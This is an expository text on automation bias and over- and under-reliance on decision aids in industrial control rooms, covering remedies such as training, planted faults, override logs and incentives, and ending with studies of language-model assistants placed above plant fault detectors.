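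Practising with the system switched off does not replace this. In another process-control simulation, people's accuracy fell far more when a diagnostic aid suddenly gave a wrong answer than when it suddenly stopped working. Operators who know the aid has gone start diagnosing the fault themselves, but they may not do so if the aid gives them a plausible wrong answer. Giving the system less to do does not seem to help either. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found complacency and automation bias whatever the aid's degree of automation.

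### Looking without seeing

Reichenbach and her co-authors tested 88 engineering students to see whether a diagnostic aid's failure during normal work would have a lasting effect. The aid gave half of them a wrong diagnosis at the start of the run. When it gave all the students a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of the 44 who had seen the earlier failure followed it (4.5%), compared with nine of the 44 who had not (20.4%). The comparison depends on only 11 errors, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

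The early failure lowered trust sharply, and trust took about 20 correct diagnoses to recover. Checking did not decline as trust returned. Participants who had experienced the early failure opened 97% of the necessary readings over the two-hour run. This suggests that, at least over two hours, a failure can improve checking without causing lasting distrust.

The 11 people who followed the wrong diagnosis made different mistakes. Six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened them all, but four could not correctly recall what they had seen. Three said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was far too low. Only one person knew that the readings contradicted the diagnosis and followed it anyway, and he could not clearly explain why. Of the 77 who caught the error, only four could not recall all the readings.

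A log of opened screens therefore overstates how much operators check. It would be better to ask the operator to type in the vibration level, or to choose "normal" or "low" for the flow, before approving the diagnosis. This takes a few seconds, and the software can compare the answer with the sensor reading. These experiments didn't test such a step, and operators might learn to fill it in by habit too.

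### What the remedies cost

The costs of different remedies are easy to underestimate. This comparison assumes, as before, that a full diagnosis takes 60 minutes and checking an explained recommendation takes 17:

| Remedy | What the operator does | Extra time per 100 recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Failures in training | Practises on missed and misdiagnosed faults | None on shift, but perhaps half a day before launch, plus refreshers |
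| Planted faults | Checks two planted wrong recommendations among the real ones | About half an hour |
| Judgement before advice | Diagnoses the pump before seeing the output | 72 hours, or 7 hours if used on one case in ten |
| Forced delay | Waits 30 seconds before approving | 50 minutes |
| Assessing the proposal | Spends three minutes comparing the proposed action with plant data | 5 hours |

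Training has the most direct evidence, which comes from the Berlin experiments. Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias. The experiments are consistent with this if "prevent" means eliminate, because a few people still followed the next wrong diagnosis even after a failure. The experiments tested people within hours of the failure, so they don't show how often a plant should repeat the training.

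### Planting faults in normal work

Planted faults could keep the effect of training from fading. Similarly, airport security software inserts pictures of weapons into X-ray images of real bags, then reveals them to the screener. On a circuit-board line, a supervisor could add a marked defective board with a false "good" rating from the AI. For the bearing detector, the software could add an old case with a wrong diagnosis to the review list.

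Planted errors soon outnumber real ones. An operator who gets ten recommendations a week from a system that is wrong 1% of the time sees a real error about every ten weeks. With one planted error added each week, the operator sees 11 errors in 110 recommendations over those ten weeks, so a system that is 99% accurate appears 90% accurate. To keep operators from trusting the system too little, the software should reveal each planted error as soon as the operator has decided, and leave it out of any accuracy figures it displays.

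The exercise must also be safe. Planted cases belong in a separate review list, because a false reading on a live display could hide a real one. The software should stop presenting them during an upset and reveal them before anyone opens a machine or changes a setting. These limits make missed alarms harder to plant than wrong diagnoses, because an operator has to find a missed fault by looking at the live plant. A site can practise missed alarms in a simulator instead.

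The closest evidence is Reichenbach's experiment, in which a wrong diagnosis at the start of the run led to fewer errors at the end. It doesn't show whether one planted error a week is too many or too few, or whether operators learn to recognise planted cases and check the others less carefully. A plant could vary the rate of planted errors between crews and compare how many real errors each crew catches. Because real errors are few, the comparison would have to run for a long time.

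### Making people judge first, or wait

In 2021, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos published an online experiment with 199 people on what they called cognitive forcing. Some participants had to decide before they saw the AI's answer, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. As a group, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the answer with an explanation. But participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others.

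Having operators judge every case before seeing the system's answer would cancel most of the intended time saving. Having them do so for a random tenth of cases would raise the average time per case from 17 minutes to about 21, but it would also give them regular practice in diagnosing faults and give the plant a continuing record of their unaided accuracy. Operators should not know in advance which cases will require a judgement, or they may save their effort for those.

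A delay is less of a burden per case but can add more time than the task itself takes. The Siemens workers took about 17 minutes to inspect 200 circuit boards, and a 30-second wait on each board would have added 100 minutes. Delays also give people the opportunity to think but don't ensure that they do. The participants who missed the low nitrogen flow had already opened every reading, including the right one, so more time might not have helped them.

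### Assessing the proposed solution

Another approach gives people the information they need to judge the advice and asks them to assess it. Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2024) tested this in *Exploring the role of judgement and shared situation awareness*, a two-phase study in which participants and a recommender system made a high-stakes decision together. The researchers varied how much relevant information the participants had, how the participants assessed the proposed solution, and how reliable the recommender was. The approach improved participants' performance and awareness of the situation, and reduced over-reliance. Participants could also tell when they should not rely on the recommender.

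*Aligning Judgment Using Task Context and Explanations to Improve Human-Recommender System Performance* (2024) compares showing people the task's context with explaining the algorithm to them. Both methods led to equal agreement on final decisions, but people who saw the context over-relied less and were better at identifying the conditions in which the AI was wrong. If both groups judged the same cases, the equal agreement suggests that people who saw the context also followed more of the AI's correct advice. Both methods increased mental demand equally.

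When a recommender proposes a lower feed rate, the display could show the tank level, feed quality and downstream demand, and ask the operator whether the new rate suits them. An operator who knows that a crew will clean the tank this afternoon could notice that the recommender lacks this information. Answering the question takes more thought than waiting 30 seconds. As with the timber kiln, at least one item should come from a source that doesn't depend on the recommender's sensors, such as a handheld reading.

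### The formaldehyde plant

The study of alarm priorities, which used a simulated formaldehyde plant, comes closer to control-room work than most of these experiments. Its 92 volunteers, mostly chemical-engineering students with some knowledge of control rooms, worked in four groups of 23. The first group had paper procedures and unprioritised alarms. The second had prioritised alarms, the third also had procedures on screen, and the fourth had all of this plus recommendations from an AI system. The AI detected faults early, described their likely consequences and adapted the procedure to the current state of the plant.

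*Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compared the performance of 87 participants in three emergencies: a pressure controller failure, a nitrogen supply failure, and a loss of cooling that caused a flood of alarms.

| Support added | Simpler emergencies | Alarm flood |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm priorities | Little difference | Fewer participants failed |
| On-screen procedures | Faster response in one of the two | Little difference |
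| AI recommendations | Faster recovery and fewer alarms in both | No clear improvement |

The gains from AI in the simpler emergencies were too large to be chance. The AI helped participants recover the plant sooner, but there is no evidence that it helped more of them recover it, because the share who failed did not differ significantly between the groups with and without AI in any emergency. The benefit of alarm priorities during the flood is less certain, because it was one of 31 comparisons between those two groups, and one or two would be expected to look significant by chance.

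*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) is a separate analysis of 47 participants, some with AI and some without. Those with AI reported less workload overall, although their workload rose during the alarm flood. In the abstract, Abbas and colleagues report that AI users had higher situation awareness (understanding of what the plant is doing and what will happen next), but in their results the AI group scored lower. Eye tracking showed that people with AI looked more at its suggestions than at the procedures. This is consistent with lower awareness but doesn't prove it, because the suggestions contained much of what people needed.

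None of the three emergencies included wrong advice. Abbas and colleagues treated the AI's recommended values as ideal and counted any departure from them as the participant's error. Someone who copied every value without looking at the plant would have scored perfectly on this measure. The experiment therefore shows how quickly people can recover a plant with good advice, but not whether they would notice bad advice. To find out, the researchers could repeat the experiment with a recommendation based on a false flow reading and record whether people open the other readings before following it.

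### Whether better AI reduces checking

If people check less as AI improves, some of the improvement disappears. Suppose a check catches 90% of the errors it covers, and operators check far less after an upgrade:

| Per 1,000 recommendations | Older system | Better system |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 30 |
| Share that operators check | 90% | 20% |
| Wrong recommendations followed | 19 | 25 |
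| Time spent checking, at 5 minutes each | 75 hours | 17 hours |

The better system makes 70% fewer errors, but more errors reach the plant. To let through no more errors than before, operators would have to check at least 41% of its recommendations. Whether the change is a loss depends on how the harm from the extra errors compares with the value of the 58 hours operators have gained for other work.

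Qi and Wang model this trade-off mathematically. A worker with limited capacity decides how much effort to put into each project. More effort makes a project more likely to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. If the worker judges the AI correctly, larger and more capable AI always improves total performance, because the worker moves effort to where it is most useful. If the worker overrates the AI, effort per project falls too far, and over a certain range a better system can lower total performance. If the worker underrates it, performance still improves, but more slowly.

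The model contains no measurements of people, so it shows that better AI could reduce performance but not how often this happens. Workers in the model can also use saved effort to take on more projects, whereas a pump operator can't choose how many bearings fail. In a plant, the saved time may go to maintenance, to other alarms or to nothing useful. The conclusion about perception applies more easily to plants. After an upgrade, operators need new figures on how often the system is wrong, so that they don't reduce their checks more than the improvement justifies.

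Even operators with accurate beliefs may not check if checking brings them no benefit. Qi and Wang cite Bastani and Cachon (2025), who showed in theory that better AI can make human vigilance harder to reward. Under the checking rule, the reward for each error caught must grow as errors become rarer for checking to stay worthwhile. If a check takes five minutes and catches 90% of errors, the reward must be worth about 9 hours of the operator's time when the system is wrong once in 100 recommendations, and about 93 hours when it is wrong once in 1,000.

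Inserting one deliberate error in every 50 recommendations cuts the time between errors to less than 5 hours, however rarely the system itself is wrong. But rewarding operators only for catching errors would encourage them to reject good advice too, so the plant should also count how often they override correct recommendations.

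## Keeping operators from rejecting a useful system

A log of overrides records how often operators reject the system's recommendations, but not why. Suppose a recommender proposes 870 degrees for a furnace, and operators on three shifts set it to 850 instead. One has noticed that the steel is thinner than the order sheet states. Another trusts their own long experience over the recommender, although the scrap records show that the recommender does better. A third thinks 870 is probably right but doesn't want the shift manager to see how often they accept the recommender's advice.

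A model by Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, helps to separate these cases. Let p be the probability that the worker's own answer is right, and κ the probability that the AI's answer is right. A worker who cares only about accuracy switches to the AI's answer when

p ≤ κ

A worker who expects others to mark them down for relying on AI switches only when

p ≤ κ − λ

where λ is the expected penalty, measured in accuracy.

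For the operator with the thin steel, p really is above κ, so the plant should add thickness to the recommender's inputs. The experienced operator overestimates p or underestimates κ, and needs evidence of whether operators or the recommender are right more often. The operator who worries about the manager may have judged both p and κ correctly. More accuracy figures would do little to persuade that operator, so the plant has to change what the manager sees or rewards.

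### When the operator knows more

Packers at the warehouses of the Chinese retailer Alibaba follow an algorithm's instructions on which box to use and in what order to fill it. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022) found in *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* that packers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages. Some packers had information the algorithm lacked and found a better solution, while others were unwilling or unable to follow the instructions exactly. An algorithm designed to fill every box as fully as possible can prescribe an arrangement that fits in theory but takes a packer several attempts.

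About three-quarters of the changes were to a larger box, according to Imdahl's slides on the study, and packing took about 50% longer. Sun and colleagues predicted which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box and adjusted the instructions for those packages in advance. In an experiment that randomly assigned orders to the old or new algorithm, this cut the rate of switching to larger boxes for these packages from 29.5% to 23.8%, and their packing time by 4.5%.

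Extra work also put off the people who stock drinks machines in Tokyo. Kawaguchi's *When Will Workers Follow an Algorithm?* tested an algorithm that chose each machine's products every week. The algorithm raised revenue in simulation but not in the field, because workers on average didn't follow it, according to a summary from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST, 2023). The workers had an incentive to increase sales, but they said they ignored the advice mainly because it added work, according to an earlier summary (HKUST, 2022).

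High-performing workers ignored the advice more than others did. That fits research cited in *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), which found that experts are often more reluctant to use algorithms. It may also be sensible, since good workers have less to gain from advice. But when Kawaguchi asked workers to forecast the sales of new products and used their forecasts as the algorithm's starting values, workers followed its advice slightly more often, and high performers became more likely than others to follow it. Either the forecasts improved the advice, or people prefer advice they have had a say in.

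A plant can use operators' knowledge in the same way. Suppose they say that one pump fails three times as often as the rest, and the repair records show the same. Its base rate is then 3% instead of 1%, which raises the predictive value of an alarm at the detector's sensitive setting from 15% to about 36%. Engineers can build this into the display so that operators can use what they know without overriding the detector.

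Operators also need to know what the system leaves out. In *Better Together?* (2025), a randomised trial in child protection, hospital admissions for child injuries fell by 21% when social workers had support from an algorithm. Workers with the algorithm made better decisions than either the workers or the algorithm alone. They knew well which information the algorithm used and which only they had. This probably helped them, but the trial didn't test it separately, because it compared having the algorithm with not having it. For the bearing detector, a line on the display would be enough: "Uses vibration, temperature and speed. Does not use oil samples or recent repairs."

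Removing people's discretion can make results worse. Ferreira and Cermeño León (2026), in *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity*, ran a field experiment at Peru's environmental enforcement agency, where either managers or an algorithm assigned cases to analysts. The share of cases that analysts finished on time was 5 percentage points lower when the algorithm assigned them. The managers may have had information about the cases or the analysts that the algorithm lacked.

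### Misjudging who is better

In their quality-control experiment, Wiczorek and Meyer gave half of the 80 students an aid that was better than they were and the other half one that was worse. Alone, the students had a sensitivity (d′) of 1.79, or about 81% right answers for someone who favours neither answer. The better aid had a d′ of 2.6 and was right 90% of the time, compared with 1.05 and 70% for the worse one. Half of each group got feedback after every decision.

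| | Better aid, feedback | Better aid, no feedback | Worse aid, feedback | Worse aid, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance with alarms | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Reliance on silence | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| d′ of the final decisions | 2.48 | 2.00 | 1.61 | 1.60 |
| Approximate share right | 89% | 84% | 79% | 79% |

Without feedback, students with the better aid did not do significantly better than students do alone, although copying it would have got them to 90%. Feedback brought them close to 90%. Students with the worse aid did worse than they had done alone, and feedback didn't help.

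These results count against the rule that people use automation when they trust it more than they trust themselves. On a five-point scale, students rated their confidence in their own decisions at 3.48 before working with an aid. After training with the aids, they rated their trust in the better one at 3.35 and the worse one at 2.53. By the rule, students with the worse aid should have ignored it, but they didn't. Students who were more confident in themselves also didn't use the aids any less.

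Feedback also did not work as the rule suggests. According to the paper's abstract, feedback raised trust, but final trust in the better aid was 3.4 with feedback and 3.3 without, a difference that could easily be chance. Students' self-confidence was higher with feedback (4.0 against 3.2), which by the rule should have made them use the aid less. This comparison is weak because students rated their confidence after working with the aid and may have been rating themselves and the aid together.

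The rule did better in the simulated milk plant, perhaps because operators there had to choose between manual and automatic control, while Wiczorek and Meyer's students could let the aid influence them a little on every product. The rule may still describe fairly well who takes over a pump, even if it fails for alarms.

Wiczorek and Meyer's conclusion that students should have ignored the worse aid is uncertain. If the aid's mistakes were independent of the students' own, even a 70% aid carried some useful information, and the ideal compliance and reliance on silence would both have been about 0.47. The students were close to both values, except that those without feedback relied too little on silence. The ideal for the better aid was about 1.23, and only the group with feedback came close. On that assumption, students used the worse aid about as much as they should have and still did worse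 than they did alone. Perhaps the aid made mistakes on the same products as they did, or they looked less carefully once they had help.

Wiczorek and Meyer attribute this to people treating the task as teamwork. People feel they should make some use of an aid they have been given, but also that they should contribute something themselves, even if it doesn't improve the result. The remedy would be to make clear who decides what. For example, a site could state that the detector's alarm is enough to order an inspection on a steadily running pump, and that the vibration analyst decides everything else.

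Feedback is harder to provide in a plant than in this experiment. An operator who accepts an alarm learns from the fitter whether it was real, but one who dismisses an alarm may hear nothing for months, so a run of lucky dismissals can look like good judgement. To correct this, the plant has to inspect some machines after operators dismiss their alarms, and tell the operators what the fitters found.

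### After a visible mistake

Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2015 that people stop using even simple algorithms after seeing them make minor mistakes, and judge algorithms more harshly than they judge human advisers. Researchers call this algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) suggests that people may tolerate few mistakes from an algorithm because they expect its predictions to be perfect.

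The term has since come to cover almost any rejection of good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) counts every failure to follow correct advice as algorithm aversion, and found it in 45.1% of cases among the general public and 44.4% among cadets at West Point, the US military academy. But people can also reject correct advice because good evidence happened to mislead them, or because they were confident. The rates measure how often people rejected correct advice, but plant managers who want to reduce those rejections also need to know the reasons for them.

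Whether an operator should give up on a system after one mistake depends on what they already know about it. If the detector has been right in 90 of 100 cases, one more error lowers its record to 90 of 101, or 89%. An operator who has seen only five alarms, four of them real, knows very little about the detector's reliability, because the exact 95% confidence interval for the share of real alarms runs from 28% to over 99%. In the first weeks, the plant can show operators the detector's validation results alongside new cases, so that they don't judge it on a few alarms alone.

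In one experiment, early errors lowered use of an AI tool, but less sharply than algorithm aversion might suggest. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool themselves and earn 50 cents if it produced the right diagram.

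| Errors seen in ten attempts | Average bid | Value of a try at that success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 cents | 45 cents |
| 3 | 24 cents | 35 cents |
| 5 | 21 cents | 25 cents |

The last column multiplies the reward by the success rate that participants had seen. Going from one error to five lowered this value by 20 cents but the average bid by only 6 cents, so people undervalued the tool most when it made few errors. Some of that caution was reasonable, because participants had to write the instructions themselves and could fail through their own mistakes. The experiment had no human adviser and no group that saw a perfect tool, so it can't show whether people judge an AI more harshly than a person or how much damage a single error does.

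Anthis and colleagues expected errors on easy diagrams to put people off more than errors on hard ones, but the bids did not differ significantly (23 and 25 cents). If the same is true in a plant, a detector that misses an obvious fault would not lose many more users than one that misses a subtle fault. The result may not apply there, because an experienced operator who can hear a bearing grinding has stronger expectations of what a detector should catch than someone looking at an unfamiliar diagram.

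Dietvorst and colleagues reported in 2018 that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. *Healthy skepticism in AI* (2026) also mentions letting people choose which algorithm to use. The plant could let the furnace operator change the recommended temperature by up to 5 degrees without giving a reason.

Letting operators adjust recommendations may do little harm. Suppose the recommended temperature is the best one and the loss grows with the square of the distance from it, so that being 5 degrees off loses one unit and being 20 degrees off loses 16. If operators reject 30 of 100 recommendations and set the furnace 20 degrees off each time, the loss is 480 units. If they instead accept all 100 but change each by 5 degrees, the loss is 100 units. Even if they change every recommendation they accept by 5 degrees, the plant gains as long as the right to adjust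 prevents at least five of the 30 rejections. When a recommendation is wrong, a small adjustment may not be enough, so operators also need to keep the right to reject it.

Operators can't adjust an alarm in this sense, but they could choose when to inspect the pump within a set time. Any such choice must stay within the operating limits.

### Old habits at Zara

Operators may also reject advice because they still work towards an older goal. *Believing in Analytics* (Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, 2023) studied the fashion retailer Zara, which built a system to recommend prices during clearance sales. In a pilot in two countries, the system raised clearance revenue by 5.8%. Zara then introduced it more widely but let a manager for each country set the final price. In the winter sales of 2010, managers followed the recommendation 61.0% of the time in countries where Zara owned the stores and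 46.4% where franchises did.

These managers' pay rose with revenue, so they had a financial incentive to follow a system that increased it. But for years they had tried to sell all the stock before the sales ended, even though leaving some unsold can bring in more money. They often cut prices that the system recommended keeping. They were also more likely to depart from its recommendations when stock was selling slowly, as one would expect if they were still trying to sell everything.

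Zara first added the expected revenue to the display, which had no significant effect. It then added a reference value showing whether that revenue was good or bad. After both changes, franchise managers followed the recommendation 9.5 percentage points more often. Managers in the other countries increased their use only slightly, according to UCLA Anderson Review.

Some of this agreement is coincidence, but coincidence would not explain the rise at the franchises after a change of display.

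A furnace operator who has spent years avoiding underheated steel may set the temperature higher than a gas-saving recommender suggests. The display could show the expected gas use and scrap at both temperatures, next to last month's averages. If the operator still prefers the higher temperature, the disagreement may be about how much scrap the plant should risk to save gas, which managers should settle.

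### When others can see who relied on the AI

Almog hired 450 American freelancers through Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. They chose a category, saw the AI's answer and could then switch to it. They knew the AI was right 85% of the time. A personnel specialist would score each worker, and a good score improved their chance of a second job at double the pay. The specialist saw how accurate every worker was and, for two-thirds of them, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer.

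| | Only accuracy visible | Use of AI also visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which workers switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Workers who did better than the AI alone | 24.7% | 18.5% |

Workers whose use of AI was visible spent about two seconds longer on their first answers, but those answers were no more accurate. The workers also got no better at spotting the AI's mistakes. In a simulation, Almog randomly overrode the right number of the other group's switches and found almost the same loss of accuracy.

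Visibility explains only part of the underuse. The workers who could be seen relying on AI scored 8.6 points below the AI's 85%, and visibility accounts for 2.7 of those points. The workers who were not observed also rejected a good deal of correct advice.

Reassurance didn't help. Every worker knew that the specialist had been told to judge only how accurately they would do the same task with the same AI. Almog also told half of the visible group that the specialist knew about their good track records, but that half used the AI no more than the other. Several explained that a good record raised expectations, which they tried to meet by using the AI less.

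Their fear had some basis. When Almog asked returning workers to score one another, with pay that depended on picking accurate colleagues, they took off 0.36 points for each percentage point of AI use and added about one point for each percentage point of accuracy. If λ is 0.36 and the AI's answer has an 85% chance of being right, a worker will keep their own answer whenever they are more than 49% sure of it. The actual change was smaller. Workers who disagreed with the AI switched to its answer 64% of the time when their AI use was hidden and 56% of the time when it was visible.

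Freelancers on a 30-minute job have no colleagues or union, and nobody blames them for equipment failures. The effect in a plant could therefore be quite different in size, and even in direction. If operators expect blame for overriding a system that later proves right, λ is negative, and they will follow the system even when their own evidence is better. In Almog's model, accuracy falls whether operators rely on the system too little or too much, so a manager who starts rewarding high acceptance rates only replaces the first problem with the second.

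It is safer to keep individual acceptance rates out of appraisals. Supervisors could see each operator's results but only the crew's overall reliance on the system, with individual logs reserved for training and incident investigations. After an incident, operators should be judged on whether their decision was reasonable given what they knew, whether they followed wrong advice or overrode correct advice. Almog did not test these measures.

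### Sorting the override log

The online fashion retailer Zalando has shown that a company can separate good overrides from bad ones. Its algorithm sets prices, and managers can replace them with a larger discount. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) used the difference in expected profit margin between the two prices to predict how well each override would do. In an experiment with 32,000 products, blocking the overrides predicted to do poorly raised profits. In another with about 650,000 products, blocking all overrides lowered revenue and had no significant effect on profits. Overrides predicted to do well had raised profits, but a count of all overrides would not have shown this.

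Zalando can block a bad discount without much risk. A plant should not automatically block an operator, least of all one who wants to shut a machine down, because the override may rest on a hazard that the system can't detect. But engineers can sort past overrides and decide what to change:

1. **Record the reason at the time.** Save the recommendation, the operator's action and the readings, and let the operator pick from a short list, such as "other evidence", "can't be done now" or "don't believe it". An operator who gives a reason after the outcome is known may fit it to the outcome.
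2. **Find out who was right.** Have fitters inspect the machine at once or at the next planned stop. Do the same for a random sample of accepted recommendations, so that there is something to compare the overrides with.
3. **Group the overrides** by reason and by condition, such as start-up or a new machine. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer improved forecasts by overriding them when past data were scarce or conditions uncertain, but made them worse under pressure from others or with poor incentives.
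4. **Add up the gains and losses** in each group, using the plant's own costs.
5. **Change the system, the work or the operator's information,** depending on what the group has in common.

Suppose operators dismissed 120 alarms on pumps with a spare connected, where a missed fault costs nine times as much as a needless check:

| Reason for dismissing the alarm | Alarms | Real faults | Net gain, in checks |
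|---|---|---|---|
| Handheld reading was normal | 40 | 1 | 39 − 9 = 30 |
| Neighbouring pump was starting | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| No fitter available | 20 | 3 | 17 − 27 = −10 |
| "Looked like another false alarm" | 30 | 7 | 23 − 63 = −40 |

Together, the dismissals saved the plant the equivalent of 10 checks, so a manager who looked only at the total might change nothing. Engineers could learn from the start-up cases and give the detector the running state of the neighbouring pump, so that operators would no longer have to override it in those cases. The handheld reading could become the standard first step after an alarm. The shortage of fitters calls for a change in staffing rather than operator training. Only the operators in the last group need correcting. They were right 23 times out of 30 and probably remember being right, so they need to see the seven faults and what they cost.

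Engineers should be careful about drawing conclusions from small groups of alarms. Even if none of 30 start-up alarms was a real fault, the 95% upper confidence bound on the true share is 9.5%, just below the 10% at which checking becomes worthwhile on these pumps. For alarms followed by a normal handheld reading, where one in 40 was a real fault, the bound is about 11%. That is above the threshold, so fitters should keep inspecting a few of those machines.

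For furnace settings, step 2 is harder because the plant sees only the result of the temperature it used. Zalando solved this by choosing at random which overrides took effect. A plant could do the same when the recommended temperature and the operator's are both well within the validated range, the operators have agreed to the trial and nobody has reported a hazard.

Operators who override the system to avoid looking dependent on it will rarely record that as their reason. Their overrides will be logged under "don't believe it", where they look like misjudgement. A plant can check for this by having the same operators judge similar cases in a private test. If they accept much more of the system's advice there than on shift, they are probably overriding it because others can see the log, and more evidence of the system's accuracy is unlikely to change that.

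## Assistants built on language models

Sorting overrides by reason works when each one answers a single recommendation from a single system. An assistant built on a language model makes this harder. The software gathers the alarm, recent readings, passages from the manual, maintenance notes and the detector's output into one prompt, and the model writes one answer from all of it. Suppose the operator asks about tonight's alarm and gets this:

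"Pump 3 probably has a damaged outer ring. Fitters replaced this bearing in March. Reduce the speed and arrange an inspection."

The first sentence comes from the detector, but the detector's score was 35%, so "probably" is too strong. The second comes from a maintenance note that may be about the neighbouring pump. The third may come from the manual, or the model may have written it without a source. All three read equally smoothly, and an operator who rejects the answer can't easily tell which part was wrong.

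### A product on sale

Honeywell launched Experion Operations Assistant, part of its control system, in March 2026. It combines past data with live readings and uses language models to warn operators of developing problems. Honeywell (2026) claims that in pilots with customers including Chevron and TotalEnergies, it predicted alarm incidents an average of 5 to 10 minutes before they would have happened. Earlier, Honeywell (2025) claimed to have forecast five events on one unit of TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery, with an average of 12 minutes' notice.

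These are the vendor's figures, and the launch announcement doesn't give the number of false predictions. Five correct forecasts would mean a predictive value of 100% if the system made no false ones, but 10% if it made 45. Forecasts are also hard to check once operators act on them, because when an event is prevented, it is hard to tell whether it would have happened. A plant could record the forecasts for some weeks without showing them to operators, and count how many of the predicted alarms occur.

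The notice may also be too short. In the earlier example of rising column pressure, the operator needed 13 minutes to understand the situation and act. Five minutes' notice would help that operator only if the assistant also made the problem much quicker to understand.

### Seven models and a specialist detector

*When LLMs Sit Above Diagnostic Tools* (Kim, 2026), a single-author preprint, tested whether diagnosis stays at least as good when an assistant is added on top of a plant's fault detector. It used seven current language models and the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant that researchers often use to compare fault detectors. There were 150 runs, 25 normal and 25 for each of five faults. The language models received a numerical summary of 52 variables and a description of the plant and the possible faults. The detector was a conventional statistical model trained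 on 300 other runs.

Each language model diagnosed every run three times. The first two prompts were identical, which showed how often the model's answer varied on the same prompt. The third prompt added one sentence giving the specialist's diagnosis.

| | Share of right diagnoses |
|---|---|
| Language models alone (average) | 64.67% |
| Language models given the specialist's diagnosis | 77.43% |
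| Specialist alone | 83.33% |
| Choosing the right source every time | 92.76% |

Adding the assistant at a plant that already had the specialist made the final diagnosis 5.9 percentage points less accurate (95% interval 0.7 to 12.0). A supplier could still truthfully advertise that the assistant was 12.8 points more accurate with the specialist's diagnosis than without it.

Kim's counts show where the errors came from:

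| Right before the model saw the specialist's diagnosis | Cases | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 580 | 9 |
| Only the specialist | 295 | 140 |
| Only the language model | 99 | 15 |
| Neither | 76 | 73 |
| Total | 1,050 | 237 |

The specialist alone would have made 175 errors. The models mostly failed by keeping a wrong answer when the specialist had the right one, which they did in 140 of 295 cases. Much less often, they gave up a right answer when the specialist was wrong (15 of 99 cases). In 14 of those 15, the plant was running normally and the model copied the specialist's false alarm.

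The averages hide large differences between the models. Kim scored them with the same two shares that Schemmer and colleagues devised for people. The figures for accuracy alone follow from Kim's counts:

| Model | Right alone | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 83% | 0 of 15 | 15 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 9 of 25 | 15 of 15 |
| Kimi K3 | 63% | 22 of 46 | 13 of 15 |
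| Qwen 3.8 | 62% | 9 of 47 | 15 of 15 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 61% | 29 of 46 | 8 of 12 |
| GLM-5.3 | 55% | 30 of 58 | 15 of 15 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53% | 56 of 58 | 3 of 12 |

Opus 5.5 was as accurate as the specialist detector but accepted none of its corrections, while Sonnet 5 accepted nearly all of them, right or wrong. If a supplier replaces one model with another, the assistant could switch from ignoring the detector to copying it while the screen looks the same to the operator.

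### Attempts to fix the problem

When told to weigh both sources and not to defer automatically to either, the models changed their answers less often. They abandoned only 6 of the 99 right answers but missed 161 of the 295 corrections, and accuracy was 76.1%. When the prompt also included the model's own earlier diagnosis, the models abandoned no right answers but missed 215 corrections, and accuracy was 72.2%. The shortfall was much the same with a different specialist detector.

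Kim also had four of the models reason for longer. Their accuracy rose by 5.2 points when they worked alone but by only 2.2 points when they had the specialist's diagnosis, and the smaller rise could be due to chance.

The results were less clear on three sets of real bearing recordings. Of 22 comparisons with enough data, the combination was clearly worse than the better source in three, clearly better in one and not clearly different in the other 18.

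On one of the bearing sets, the models resisted wrong diagnoses better when the vibration summary included the frequencies at which each kind of damage should produce a peak. In one example, damage to the outer ring should have produced a peak at 107.3 hertz, and there was a strong one at 108.4. Kim gave the models either this kind of summary or a general one, then added a deliberately wrong diagnosis. Among cases that the models had diagnosed correctly from both summaries, the share of answers overturned by the wrong diagnosis was about 25 percentage points lower with the frequencies. Regrouping the chemical plant's measurements by subsystem had no such effect, perhaps because it added no information.

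The size of the shortfall may differ at other plants. Kim chose a specialist that made enough errors for the models to have something to correct, so a more accurate specialist would leave less room for improvement. The prompt also stated that the specialist's diagnosis was not itself physical evidence, which may have led the models to discount it. No operators took part, so the experiment can't show what people would do with either answer.

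### Keeping the detector's output visible

Kim recommends testing any such assistant against the best single source as well as against the language model alone. For the bearing detector, engineers would test the detector alone, the assistant without the detector's output and the assistant with it, all on the same confirmed cases. If the assistant with the detector's output is less accurate than the detector alone, it should not make the final diagnosis, but it can still find the manual page or summarise the pump's history. Engineers should also run each case more than once, because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt.

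The display should show the detector's output and score beside the assistant's answer. In the 236 cases in Kim's data where exactly one of the two final diagnoses was right, the specialist was right in 149 (63%) and the language model in 87. An operator who saw both diagnoses and chose correctly whenever either was right would have been right in 91.6% of all cases, compared with 77.4% for one who saw and followed only the assistant's answer. No real operator would choose perfectly, but a disagreement on the screen at least shows which cases need a handheld reading.

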